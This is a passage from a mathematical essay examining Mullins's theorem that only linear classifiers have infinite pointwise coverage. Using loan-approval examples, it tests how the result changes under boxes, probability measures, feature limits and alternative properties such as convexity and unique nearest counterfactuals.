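| Loan rule: approve if the score is above 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Approve only inside a disc of radius 2 | 2 | infinite |
| Approve above 0, refuse below −5, review in between | 0.5 | infinite |
| Tree: approve if income is above 4 and debt is below 2 | 0 | infinite |
| One label for rational numbers, another for irrational | 0 | 0 |

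In the second row, every approved applicant has a coverage of exactly 2, wherever they are in the approval disc, because the disc itself is an anchor of radius 2 and no larger disc fits inside it. A refused applicant has infinite coverage, because a straight line can separate them from the disc, and the half-plane on their side can serve as the anchor. An approval disc of radius r gives approved applicants a coverage of r, so even a very slightly curved boundary leaves coverage finite on one side.

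The lender in the third row has only flat boundaries but uses three labels. The review band is 1 unit wide, so a disc inside it can have a radius of at most 0.5.

With the tree, refused applicants have infinite coverage, since each of them is in a half-plane where the lender refuses everyone. Approved applicants have finite coverage, which shrinks towards 0 as they get closer to the corner at (4, 2). Any sharp corner in a boundary has this effect, so a tree with one corner has the same smallest coverage as a neural network with thousands. The tree's smallest coverage is also lower than the disc's, though few people would find the disc easier to explain. The theorem identifies the classifiers at the top of the scale, but the scale is not much use for ranking the rest.

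### Why linear classifiers have infinite coverage

The refused applicant at (5, 3) is 0.4 from the boundary. The point (−55, 83) is 100 units from the applicant, directly away from the boundary, so it is 100.4 from the boundary. A disc of radius 100.3 around this point contains the applicant but does not reach the boundary, so the lender refuses everyone in it. Moving 1,000 units away instead gives a disc of radius 1,000.3, and there is no limit to how large the disc can be.

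The same construction works for any labelled point in any number of dimensions. If the point is a distance d from the hyperplane, we can move a distance t from the point, directly away from the hyperplane, and draw a ball of radius t + d/2 centred there. The ball contains the point because t is less than t + d/2. It does not reach the hyperplane because its radius is less than t + d, the distance from its centre to the hyperplane. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the coverage is infinite.

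If each ball had to be centred on the applicant, coverage would be the distance to the boundary, which is 0.4 here. If the centre can be chosen freely, someone who barely missed getting the loan has the same infinite coverage as someone who was nowhere near it. But the centre may not make sense as a person. Here it represents somebody with an income of minus 550,000 and a debt of 830,000, and it is hard to imagine the lender explaining a refusal by the applicant's closeness to such a person.

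### Why no other classifier has it

Now suppose only that a classifier has at least two labels and infinite coverage at every labelled point. We need to show that its label regions are two half-spaces separated only by a hyperplane.

By assumption, a labelled point x lies in a sequence of balls B₁, B₂, B₃, … that stay inside its label region and have radii that grow without limit. The key step is to show that together these balls fill an open half-space with x on its boundary. The idea is that the surface of a very large ball is almost flat near any given point. Mullins credits the proof of this step jointly to Paul Larson.

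We choose coordinates that put x at the origin, and let ball k have centre qₖ and radius rₖ. Since the ball contains x, ‖qₖ‖ is less than rₖ. If the centres all stay within some fixed distance of x, the growing balls eventually contain any given point, so they fill the whole space and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, we can drop some of the balls so that the remaining centres move away from x without limit.

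Let sₖ = qₖ/‖qₖ‖ be the direction from x to the centre of ball k. An infinite sequence of directions always has a subsequence that converges to some direction s, so we keep only the balls in that subsequence. The half-space we want is H, the set of points p with p·s > 0.

Take any point p in H. Ball k contains p if ‖p − qₖ‖ < rₖ. Because ‖qₖ‖ < rₖ, it is enough that ‖p − qₖ‖ < ‖qₖ‖. Squaring both sides and cancelling ‖qₖ‖² turns this into

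‖p‖² < 2‖qₖ‖(p·sₖ).

The left side does not depend on k. On the right, p·sₖ approaches p·s, which is positive, while ‖qₖ‖ grows without limit. The inequality therefore holds once k is large enough, so p is in one of the balls. This is true of every p in H, so the balls fill H.

For example, let x be the refused applicant at (5, 3), and let the centres of the discs move directly away from the boundary, as before. A second applicant, at (12.4, 9.8), is 1 unit further from the boundary than x and 10 units along it, so ‖p‖² = 1 + 100 = 101 and p·s = 1. The inequality becomes 101 < 2‖qₖ‖, so any disc whose centre is more than 50.5 units from x contains the second applicant.

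All the balls lie in x's label region, so that region contains the half-space H. The same argument applies to every labelled point, so each one is on the boundary of an open half-space whose points all have its label.

Next, take two points with different labels. Their half-spaces cannot overlap, because no point has two labels. If the boundaries of two half-spaces are not parallel, the half-spaces overlap. In the plane, for example, two crossing lines make four wedges, and one wedge belongs to both half-planes. If the boundaries are parallel and the half-spaces face the same way, one contains the other. So the boundaries must be parallel, and the half-spaces must face away from each other.

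There can therefore be no third label. Its half-space would have to face the opposite way from both of the others, but those two already face opposite ways.

So there are exactly two label regions, A and B. We can rotate the space so that the half-spaces in A face up and those in B face down. Each point z in A is on the boundary of an upward-facing half-space inside A, so A contains everything higher than z. These half-spaces are nested, and B contains everything below one of its own points, so the union of the half-spaces is everything above some level m.

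A point lies on the edge of its own half-space rather than in it, so we still need to check that the union includes all of A. Any point w in A has an anchor, and the anchor contains a slightly lower point that is also in A. This lower point's half-space contains w. Therefore A is exactly the set of points above m. By the same argument, B is exactly the set of points below some level m′.

If there were a gap between the two levels, the points in it would have no label, so they would belong to the refinement set. But a gap of any width contains a ball, which has positive volume, and the refinement set has measure zero. The two levels must therefore be the same, and only a hyperplane lies between the regions, which completes the proof.

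The printed proof contains a few slips, all of them easy to correct and none affecting the theorem. In two places Mullins writes that two half-spaces without parallel boundaries would have a non-empty "union". This should be "intersection", since a union of half-spaces is never empty. Mullins also places a ball in the middle of the supposed gap and allows any radius smaller than the gap's width, but the radius can be at most half the width. The proof that linear classifiers have infinite coverage requires only that the radii increase, but they must increase without limit.

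### Classifiers that label every point

The classifiers people use label the points on their boundaries. Mullins calls a classifier ordinary if its refinement set is empty, and no ordinary classifier with more than one label has infinite pointwise coverage. Applying the theorem to practice therefore requires a link between ordinary classifiers and refined ones, so Mullins asks which ordinary classifiers become refined linear classifiers when a negligible set is removed.

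The classifiers that qualify are those that give one label to everything on one side of a hyperplane and another label to everything on the other. They can label points on the hyperplane itself in any way. The lender could refuse everyone who scores exactly 0, approve them all, approve only those who earn more than 50,000, or send them to manual review, which would be a third label. Mullins calls all of these generalized binary linear classifiers. Each differs from an ordinary linear classifier only on a set of measure zero. Mullins suggests that the usual version, which gives the whole boundary the same label as one of the sides, is in some sense more natural, but pointwise coverage gives no reason to prefer it.

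A classifier can be very close to linear in its decisions and still get a very low score, if the difference is small but not negligible. Suppose that the lender reviews everyone with a score from −0.05 to 0, instead of only applicants who score exactly 0. The review band is 0.01 units wide, so the coverage inside it is 0.005. This lender treats almost everybody the same way as the original one, yet its smallest coverage has fallen from infinite to 0.005, and a thinner band would reduce it further.

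### How much the theorem adds

Mullins calls the result "unsurprising" but argues that it provides a foundation for our intuitions about linear classifiers and supports the usefulness of the framework. It can't easily do both, because if we trust the framework for agreeing with the intuition, we can't then use the framework as independent support for the intuition. The more secure gain is that the theorem identifies one exact sense in which linear classifiers, and no others, are the most explainable, so anyone who doubts that this sense matters can say which definition they reject.

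The theorem seems to have drawn no published criticism, and only Mullins appears to have built on it. Mullins's 2023 paper mentions it only briefly, as "a prior attempt" to express rule-based explanations in terms of topology, and takes a different approach. The paper defines explainability relative to a scheme, which consists of a feature space, a family of shapes for the explanations, and a measure of their size. A classifier is explainable under a scheme if every point has an explanation, apart from a negligible set of edge cases. The paper proves that a classifier is explainable exactly when each label region consists of an open set, meaning one that shapes of the chosen kind can fill, together with a negligible set.

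Linear classifiers pass this test, but so do nearly all others. Mullins conjectures that every classifier in actual use is explainable in this sense under a typical scheme, and proves that if several classifiers are explainable, so is their majority vote. For example, if one loan officer approves anyone with income above 40,000, a second approves anyone with debt below 20,000, and a third approves nobody, their majority vote gives the same decisions as the two-test tree. By the 2023 definition, this vote is as explainable as the loan rule, but in the 2019 theory the tree's smallest coverage is 0 and the loan rule's is infinite.

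The difference is that the newer definition requires an explanation to exist but sets no minimum size. Mullins considers adding a minimum but leaves the problem open, finding that it breaks the theory's topological structure, which needs arbitrarily small explanations. A fixed minimum would not single out linear classifiers either. If every explanation had to be a ball with a radius of at least 2, the lender who approves only inside a disc of radius 2 would still pass. To leave only linear classifiers, the definition would have to require balls of arbitrarily large radius.

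## How far does the theorem depend on its measure of explanation?

Linear classifiers remain the most explainable under most changes to Mullins's definitions, though often tied with other classifiers. One natural combination of changes removes nearly all linear classifiers from the top position. Mullins mentions some of the alternatives without working them out, so the calculations below are original except where credited to others.

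### Boxes instead of balls

In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give an example rule that predicts a good loan if the borrower's FICO score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. With numerical features, such a rule describes a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Boxes are easier to put into words than balls. Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, argue that a box has a natural interpretation, while ellipsoids and general polytopes do not. In their example, a bank rejects a 22-year-old who wants to borrow €4,000 for a car, because a model rates the loan as a moderate risk. The box around this customer covers amounts from €4,000 to €5,389, ages from 19 to 22 and every purpose, so the bank can say that the risk would be moderate even if the loan were for furniture. A disc over income and debt doesn't give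 independent ranges, because the debts it allows depend on income.

Suppose anchors are boxes, and the size of a box is half its shortest side, which corresponds to the radius of a ball. The loan rule still has unlimited coverage. The refused applicant at (5, 3) has a score of −2, and anyone who earns no more and owes no less scores −2 or lower. These people fill a quarter of the plane with its corner at the applicant, which has room for squares of any size. The boxes can even extend a little past the applicant, since the lender refuses everyone with an income below 52,000 and a debt above 28,000. Those two limits explain the refusal much better than a disc centred on somebody with a negative income.

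But with squares, the tree that approves incomes above 40,000 with debts below 20,000 also has unlimited coverage, because its "approve" region is a quadrant and squares of any size fit into the corner. With discs, an approved applicant at (4.1, 1.9) has a coverage of only 0.34, because any larger disc containing that point would cross the region's boundary. Switching from discs to squares therefore moves the tree from the bottom of the scale to a tie with the loan rule.

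The tree's two thresholds divide the plane into four quadrants, and a lender could give each its own label, so the limit of two labels disappears as well. A lender could also merge opposite quadrants and approve only applicants who pass exactly one of the two tests. This rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), is a standard example of one that no linear classifier can reproduce. It would reject an applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 10,000, but approve the same applicant if they owed 30,000. Few people would call this rule easy to justify, yet its coverage is unlimited everywhere off the boundaries.

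Monotone rules, under which more income never hurts and more debt never helps, are a more sensible group of winners. If such a rule refuses an applicant, it also refuses everyone who earns no more and owes no less, so each refused applicant is at the corner of a refused quadrant with room for large squares. Each approved applicant has an approved quadrant in the opposite direction. The boundary can curve or rise in steps, as a scorecard's does. For a lender, the fact that income and debt each always count in the same direction may be a better reason to call a rule explainable than a flat boundary, but the box measure doesn't single out monotone rules either, because XOR ties with them.

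Boxes change the result because they have corners. One step in the original proof needs growing balls to fill at least a half-space. A square's corner stays a right angle at any size, so growing squares may fill only a quadrant.

Mullins places this step in a family of known results, citing a survey by Bandyopadhyay and Lin (2001), *Some Properties Related to Nested Sequence of Balls in Banach Spaces*. A Banach space has a notion of length that need not be the usual one, so its "balls" can be cubes or other shapes. Bandyopadhyay, Fonf and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of Nested Sequences of Balls in Banach Spaces*, state a theorem by L. P. Vlasov about sequences of balls that grow without limit, each containing the one before. The theorem gives the exact condition under which every such sequence fills either a half-space or the whole space. With finitely many features, the condition amounts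 to the balls having no corners or edges. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also prove a version for shapes with corners, where the growing balls fill an intersection of half-spaces, with at most two half-spaces for squares and at most n for cubes in n dimensions.

This settles the question for any convex shape that is symmetric about its centre and can be scaled and moved but not rotated. Linear classifiers always have unlimited coverage, and they are the only classifiers that have it if and only if the shape has no corners or sharp edges. Ellipses would therefore work as well as circles. So would squares with very slightly rounded corners, even though they would look the same as the true squares that also give the tree and XOR unlimited coverage.

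### Probability instead of radius

A ball with an enormous radius may contain hardly any real cases. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage as a share of cases, which avoids this problem. Later work such as *MAnchors* (2025), a method for finding these rules faster, also compares rules by coverage.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, come close to combining this idea with Mullins's worst case. Their "local mass" is the probability of the region to which an explanation applies, and their "locality" is the smallest local mass over all points. They study whether outsiders can check explanations by comparing them with decisions in other cases, without assuming that larger regions are better. Such checks require several cases in the same region, and the paper shows that they become impractical when the regions are too small.

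Suppose that coverage is measured by probability, and that income and debt are independent and normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from its average. For any applicant not on a linear boundary, larger and larger discs can include nearly everyone on the same side, so the coverage is the probability that an applicant falls on that side. A linear rule that approves 90% of applicants and refuses 10% therefore has a smallest coverage of 0.10.

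A round boundary can have a higher smallest coverage than the linear rule. Suppose a lender approves only applicants within a distance of 0.73 from the average. The approval disc has a probability of 1 − exp(−0.73²/2), or about 0.23. Any disc of refused applicants lies on the far side of some line tangent to the approval disc, and that side also has a probability of about 0.23. The smallest coverage is therefore about 0.23, more than twice that of the linear rule.

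The highest value for a classifier with more than one label is one half, because anchors with different labels cannot overlap. Only an even linear split reaches it. A classifier with this value must have two discs with different labels, each with a probability as close to one half as we like. A straight line separates the two discs, which together contain almost all the probability. As their probabilities approach one half, each disc must expand to fill its side of the line, and the line must split the applicants evenly. This argument works for any distribution whose density is positive everywhere.

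So linear classifiers still score highest, but only those that give both labels equally often. A fraud detector that flags one transaction in a hundred has a smallest coverage of at most 0.01, whatever the shape of its boundary. Among lenders who refuse 10% of applicants, none scores higher than one with a linear rule, but a lender who refuses the 10% closest to the average scores the same. That lender's refused applicants have a coverage of 0.10 and its approved applicants about 0.32.

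### Boxes and probability together

Ribeiro and colleagues use both boxes and probability. The highest possible minimum coverage is again one half, but the only classifiers that reach it are even splits on a single feature, such as approving everyone with an above-median income. Two boxes can together fill the plane only if they meet along a line parallel to an axis.

Slanted linear rules do very badly. Follow the loan rule's boundary towards ever larger incomes and debts, and consider a refused applicant just above it. Any box that explains this refusal can contain hardly anyone who earns more or owes less than the applicant, and almost nobody owes that much. The coverage shrinks towards 0. The winners under the four combinations are:

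| Anchor | Size is radius, or half the shortest side | Size is probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | All linear classifiers, and no others | Linear classifiers that split the cases evenly |
| Box | Linear classifiers, monotone rules, XOR and others | Even splits on a single feature |

More features make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier adds up n independent, normally distributed features with equal weights and splits the cases evenly. The most probable box on the positive side requires every feature to be above average, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With 10 features that is 1 in 1,024, so no rule of this kind can explain more than about 0.1% of cases, even though the boundary is flat. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise warn that the regions where local explanations apply are often exponentially small in the number of features.

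Real anchors do better than this, partly because they allow exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues required a rule to hold in at least 95% of the cases it covers. They trained three types of model on each of three datasets, and found these average coverages:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | 400 boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
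| Bad loan | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

The linear model came first every time, which somewhat supports the idea that flat boundaries allow more general explanations. But it never led the trees by more than 2 percentage points, and the dataset mattered far more than which of these two models was used. The figures also depend on the search method. Dandl and colleagues point out that Anchors can miss larger boxes because it either lets a feature vary over its full range or fixes it at its value (or within a range chosen beforehand).

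Cases near a boundary are particularly hard to explain with rules. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation. In Mullins's theory, by contrast, being close to a flat boundary doesn't reduce coverage.

If anchors could have exceptions, linear classifiers would also no longer be uniquely the most explainable in the original theory with balls and radii. In the normally distributed example, suppose the "approve" region is a disc of radius 100 whose edge passes through the average applicant. If anchors must be perfect, this classifier's smallest coverage is 100. The half-plane that touches the disc at the average applicant contains the whole disc, and the lender approves about 99.6% of the people in it. With a 95% standard, balls that approximate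 this half-plane are valid anchors, so approved applicants have unlimited coverage, as refused applicants already did.

### Three or more labels

With several labels, a linear classifier scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses this definition, for example. The boundaries are flat, but the regions are usually not half-spaces, so the theorem does not apply.

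If three labels have weight vectors of equal length that point 120 degrees apart, their regions are three 120-degree wedges that meet at a corner. A disc centred on the line that bisects a wedge, at a distance c from the corner, can have a radius of at most c·sin 60°, or 0.866c. It contains a point on the same line at a distance t from the corner only if 0.134c is less than t, so c can be at most 7.46t and the radius at most 6.46t. The coverage is therefore 6.46 at a distance of 1 and about 0.06 at a distance of 0.01, and it falls to 0 at the corner. A three-way linear classifier can therefore have the same smallest coverage as the two-test tree.

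The regions can also be parallel bands, as with the lender who reviews middle-range scores. Widening the review band always increases the smallest coverage but never makes it infinite, so no three-label classifier is the most explainable.

Linear classifiers have unlimited coverage with any number of labels if each explanation only has to compare two of them. For example, an applicant may want to know why the lender refused the application instead of sending it for review. The answer depends only on which of those two labels has the higher score, and the points where one linear score exceeds another form a half-space.

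### Other ways to summarise a classifier

The smallest coverage depends only on the worst place on the boundary, so a single corner can reduce it to 0. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (Lew, Bonalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a generalisation of Blaschke's rolling theorem for bounded, connected regions. Under this theorem, balls of every radius up to R can roll along the whole boundary, inside and outside, exactly when the boundary is smooth and its direction changes by at most 1/R per unit of distance. The smallest coverage therefore measures how sharply the boundary bends and how narrow the regions become.

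A rule's smallest coverage can rise even as the rule becomes more complicated. If the lender with the two-test tree rounds off the corner at (4, 2) with an arc of radius 0.1, the smallest coverage rises from 0 to 0.1. Only a few applicants within 1,000 of both thresholds get a different decision, but a rule that had two short conditions now needs the equation of a circle.

If the radii were averaged instead, the tree and the small approval disc would tie with the loan rule, because the average is infinite whenever a positive share of applicants has infinite coverage. Averaging probabilities works better. The linear rule that refuses 10% of applicants has an average coverage of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with about 0.30 for the lender who refuses the 10% closest to the average.

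At any given refusal rate, only linear classifiers achieve the highest average coverage. An applicant's coverage can't exceed the probability of their label region, and the average reaches this limit only if discs can take in nearly all of both regions, which is possible only when the regions are two half-spaces. Comparisons between refusal rates are still unreliable, though, because the average favours lopsided splits, whereas the worst case favours even ones. A linear rule that refuses 1% of applicants scores 0.98 on average, and a lender who refuses nobody scores 1.

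We could instead centre each ball on the applicant, so that coverage becomes the distance to the boundary, and ask how many applicants are close to the boundary. For normally distributed features, the answer follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains. If we enlarge regions of equal probability by adding every point within a distance ε, the total probability is smallest for a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that only half-spaces reach this minimum.

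For the two lenders who refuse 10% of applicants, approved applicants within half a standard deviation of a refusal make up about 12% of all applicants under the linear rule and about 27% under the disc. This version gives linear classifiers a unique advantage at every refusal rate, and it doesn't require balls centred on people who could not exist.

It may also be less fragile than the original measure, which a very thin review band can ruin. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) proves, for the closely related problem of minimising the boundary, that a nearly optimal region must be close to a half-space in any number of dimensions. The main weakness of this approach is that it requires a normal distribution, which incomes and debts rarely follow.

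### Features with limits

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) compares boxes by volume and requires a minimum and a maximum for every feature, as real features have limits. Without these limits, a box could extend forever along an irrelevant feature and have infinite volume, even if it were very narrow in the features that matter.

Suppose incomes and debts both run from 0 to 100,000, and anchors must stay within these limits. In units of 10,000, no disc can have a radius above 5, so infinite coverage is impossible. A larger problem is that discs don't fit into the corners of the allowed square. Somebody with an income of 100 and a debt of 100 has a coverage of at most 0.034, even if the lender refuses everyone. This limit falls to 0 at the corner itself, so the smallest coverage is 0 for every classifier and the measure can't rank them.

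Squares do fit into these corners, but the loan rule then has a smallest coverage of 0. Its boundary meets the bottom of the allowed square at an acute angle, where income is about 16,670 and debt is 0, and only tiny squares fit into the tip of the "approve" region there. By contrast, approving everyone with an income above 50,000 creates two rectangles, and every applicant off the boundary has a coverage of 2.5. Splitting debt at 50,000 as well, to make four quadrants, gives the same value.

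The original theorem holds again if discs can extend beyond the limits and only the possible applicants inside them need to have the same label. Nearly the same proof then shows that only flat boundaries have unlimited coverage. But most of each large disc then represents applicants who can't exist.

### Other coordinates

Mullins notes that coverage depends on the scale of the features, because stretching an axis turns balls into ellipsoids. Rescaling changes finite coverage values but not infinite ones. Stretching, rotating or shifting the axes turns every half-space into another half-space, so linear classifiers remain the only ones with infinite coverage.

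Taking the logarithm of income is different. With u = ln(income), the loan rule becomes

3eᵘ − 4·debt − 5 > 0,

and its boundary is a curve. The refused applicants are on the inside of the bend, where the smallest coverage is now about 2.6. Everyone with a positive income still gets the same decision as before. A rule that is linear in log income has unlimited coverage in the new coordinates, but not in the old ones. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale.

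Boxes have the opposite strengths. If income is replaced by its logarithm, boxes remain boxes and a monotone rule stays monotone. Coverage doesn't change if size is measured by probability. If size is measured by volume, the larger of two boxes remains the larger after any scaling or shifting of the features, as Havasi and colleagues point out. But boxes are sensitive to rotation. If the lender used income plus debt and income minus debt as its features, the tree's boundaries would run diagonally, and its smallest coverage would fall back to 0. This dependence on the axes may be an advantage, since "income" means more to an applicant than "income plus debt".

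If we may choose any features, every classifier that compares a score with a threshold becomes linear, because we can use the score as the only feature. A neural network that approves applicants when its output exceeds 0 is then a linear classifier with one weight and unlimited coverage. So we can use the theorem to compare classifiers only after the features are fixed, and it doesn't measure whether anyone understands those features.

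### What the ball leaves out

Even with fixed and familiar features, the measure treats all linear rules alike, however many weights they have. Rule-based methods at least allow complexity to be counted. *Nothing Else Matters* uses the length of a rule as a proxy for the effort needed to understand it, and Dandl and colleagues warn that a box is harder to interpret if it has as many dimensions as the dataset. They want methods that let users hold some features fixed, whereas a ball always involves every feature, including those with a weight of zero.

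This makes balls impractical as explanations. In n dimensions, a ball needs n numbers for its centre and one for its radius, as many as the linear rule needs. To check whether another applicant is inside, someone must find n differences, square them, add them up and compare the total with the squared radius. Applying the linear rule takes less work and classifies every applicant, so anyone who can use the ball would be better off with the rule.

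Another difficulty with preferring ever larger balls is that, for a linear classifier, they can eventually include any given person on the applicant's side of the boundary. The best explanations then come close to "you are on the side that the lender refuses". Mullins's requirement of simplicity was meant to exclude such empty answers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a similar problem at the extreme, where a local explanation that applied to the whole space would replace the classifier. One can reply that a half-space, unlike most label regions, has a short description, so naming the side does tell the applicant something. But the description is short because of the formula with its weights, and coverage doesn't take the formula or its weights into account.

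## What other properties do only linear classifiers have?

To explain a refusal, a lender might tell the applicant that it refused similar people on either side of them, that a particular change is the smallest that would get them the loan, or that another 10,000 of debt lowers anyone's score by 4 points. These explanations are more natural than describing a ball, and each corresponds to a property that, under suitable assumptions, only linear classifiers have. The assumptions differ from those behind infinite pointwise coverage, and some are easier to accept.

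### Everyone in between gets the same label

Because the loan rule's "refuse" region is convex, the lender can justify refusing the applicant at (5, 3) by pointing to two other refused applicants, at (4, 2) and (6, 4), on either side. For the same reasoning to work with approvals, both regions must be convex, which makes the classifier linear:

*If two non-empty convex sets fill n-dimensional space without overlapping, some hyperplane has only points of one set strictly on one side and only points of the other set strictly on the other.*

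The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem. For any two non-overlapping convex sets A and B, there are weights w, not all zero, and a threshold c such that w·x ≥ c for every x in A and w·x ≤ c for every x in B. A point with w·x > c can't be in B, so it must be in A, because the two sets fill the space. Likewise, every point with w·x < c is in B.

The two-test tree and the lender who approves only inside a disc each pass half of this test, because their "approve" regions are convex but their "deny" regions are not.

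Mathematicians call a convex set with a convex complement a hemispace. *Characterization of tropical hemispaces by (P,R)-decompositions* (Katz, Nitica and Sergeev, 2014) lists several other names for it, including "convex halfspace". A hemispace can include part of its boundary, but only certain parts. Among people who score exactly 0, the lender could approve only those who earn more than 50,000, but not only those who earn between 50,000 and 70,000, because there would be refused applicants on both sides of that range. Mullins's theory allows either rule. *Characterizations of Faces of Convex Sets in Infinite-dimensional Vector Spaces* (Gorokhovik, 2025) uses "step-affine" functions, which amount to a list of linear rules where each rule applies only if every earlier one gives a score of exactly 0.

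People can also reason this way from past decisions when there is no formula. Suppose a lender has decided a limited number of cases by hand, and treats any weighted average of refused applicants as a refusal and any weighted average of approved ones as an approval. If these two rules never conflict, the two sets of averages are convex and don't overlap. *Stone's separation theorem*, which is in the computer-checked library mathlib, then extends them to two convex sets that fill the space. Reasoning this way is therefore consistent exactly when some linear classifier reproduces all the past decisions.

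### Natural concepts and typical cases

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces gives convexity a psychological meaning. The theory represents things as points in a space of qualities. It defines a natural property as a convex region of a single domain, such as colour or taste, as quoted in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018). According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors supports this definition with experimental evidence on how people divide up colours and by arguing that convex regions are easy to learn.

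The lender would need a linear rule if "approve" and "refuse" both had to be natural properties, but it isn't clear that both should be. "Orange" may well be a convex region of colour space, but "not orange" includes red and yellow, which have orange between them, so it isn't convex. Income and debt may also belong to different domains, and the definition covers only one domain at a time.

Gärdenfors also considers assigning each case to the nearest prototype, or typical case. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) notes that with straight-line distance this always produces convex regions. With only two prototypes, the boundary is the line halfway between them, so the classifier is linear. For example, the loan rule gives the same decisions as checking whether an applicant is closer to a typical approved applicant at (8.5, 2) or a typical refused one at (5.5, 6). The applicant at (5, 3) is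 3.64 units from the approved one and 3.04 from the refused one, so "You are more like our typical refused applicant" is an accurate explanation. The prototypes are not unique, though, since any two points that mirror each other across the boundary give the same rule.

### What "between" means

Unlike infinite coverage, convexity doesn't depend on how we measure distance, and it still applies when features have limits. If incomes and debts both run from 0 to 100,000, the possible applicants form a square, and the same proof shows that two convex regions that divide it must meet along a straight line.

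However, an applicant may understand "between" differently. Many people would say that someone is between two others if their income and debt are each between those of the other two. This is betweenness under city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each feature. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces* points out that only boxes parallel to the axes are convex under this definition. The loan rule fails this test because it refuses the applicants at (1, 0) and (10, 8) but approves the one at (9, 1), who is between them. The only two-label classifiers that pass are thresholds on a single feature.

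With three or more labels, even ordinary convexity no longer singles out linear rules. The tree that gives each of its four quadrants a different label has convex regions and is equivalent to choosing the highest of four linear scores, but other trees with convex regions have no such equivalent. For example, a lender might refuse applicants with incomes below 40,000 and, among the rest, approve those with debts below 20,000 and review the others. The three regions are convex, but they meet in a T shape, which choosing the highest of three linear scores cannot produce.

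No three linear scores can reproduce this tree. The "refuse" score would have to tie with each of the others along the line where income is 40,000, so "approve" and "review" would also tie there. They must also tie along the line where debt is 20,000, and two linear scores that tie on two different lines are equal everywhere.

### Only one smallest change

For a linear classifier and straight-line distance, there is always exactly one smallest change that reaches the boundary. With other classifiers, several changes can tie for smallest. If the lender approves only inside a disc, an applicant at its centre is equally close to refusal in every direction. Under the two-test tree, an approved applicant at (6, 0) has two nearest points on the boundary, one with 20,000 less income and one with 20,000 more debt.

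The general result, often called the Bunt–Motzkin theorem, is that a closed set (one that includes its boundary) is convex if every point of the space has exactly one nearest point in it. Gutev (2026), in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*, credits the result to Bunt in 1934 and Kritikos in 1938, and says Motzkin's 1935 proof covered only the plane. Conversely, if a non-empty closed set is convex, every point of the space has exactly one nearest point in it (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Chebyshev set*).

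To apply the theorem to a classifier, we count boundary points as part of both regions. Otherwise, under the loan rule, a rejected applicant would have no nearest approved applicant, because another approved applicant would always be slightly closer to the line. We also require each region to contain a ball and the boundary to contain none, which excludes cases such as a lender who approves only one exact combination of income and debt. Under these conditions, if every applicant has exactly one nearest point with the other label, both regions are convex, and the separation argument shows that the boundary is a hyperplane.

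*Chebyshev Sets* (Fletcher and Moors, 2014) proves the theorem using growing balls, as Mullins does. Let K be the closed set, x a point outside it, and p the point of K nearest to x.

1. Move x directly away from p. We want to show that p stays the nearest point however far x goes. Suppose instead that this is true only as far as some point x₀. Take a small ball around x₀ and send each point y in it to the place on its surface directly opposite y's own nearest point in K. Nearest points vary continuously when they are unique, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that some y stays where it is. Then x₀ lies between y and y's nearest point. Points on that segment all have the same nearest point, so it must be p. But y is further from p than x₀ is, in the same direction, which contradicts the choice of x₀.
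2. As x moves away, draw the open ball around it that has p on its surface. None of these balls contains a point of K. They grow without limit, and together they fill the open half-space that has p on its boundary and faces towards x.
3. This half-space contains the original x and nothing from K. Every point outside K therefore lies in a half-space that misses K, so K is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

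### Ties and near-ties

The second step fails if the balls have corners, as they do under city-block distance. Fletcher and Moors give the example of a zigzag boundary. Suppose a lender's debt limit rises from 10,000 to 20,000 as income goes from 0 to 20,000, falls back to 10,000 at an income of 40,000, and keeps alternating. Changing income moves the limit by only half as much, so the smallest change is always to debt alone. Every applicant therefore has exactly one nearest counterfactual, even though hardly anyone would defend this lending rule.

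Linear rules can have ties under city-block distance. If a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 20,000, an applicant at (5, 4) is 10,000 short. They could make up the difference with more income, less debt or any mixture of the two, and the distance would be the same. The earlier loan rule has no such ties because debt has the larger weight, so changing debt alone always requires the smallest change. Ties occur when two features share the largest weight, ignoring signs, which is more likely with the small whole-number weights that make a rule easy to read.

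Unique counterfactuals therefore single out all linear classifiers only if the balls have neither corners nor flat sides. Infinite coverage requires only that the balls have no corners.

A more practical objection is that lenders mainly have to explain refusals. If only refused applicants need a unique nearest counterfactual, any convex approval region is enough, including the disc and the two-test tree's approval region.

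Exact ties are also rare. Fletcher and Moors show that, with straight-line distance, the points with more than one nearest point in a closed set have measure zero. They also report a result by Stečkin that implies these points form a meagre set. Mullins ignores the boundary because it is negligible in these two ways. If we ignored ties for the same reason, every classifier would have unique nearest counterfactuals.

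Near-ties are harder to dismiss. Suppose two applicants are on opposite sides of the centre of an approval disc of radius 2, each 0.01 units from it. They are almost identical, but their nearest refusals are 4 units apart. This can't happen if the set of refusals is convex. Fletcher and Moors include a theorem by Phelps that a set with unique nearest points is convex exactly when any two people's nearest points in it are never further apart than the people themselves.

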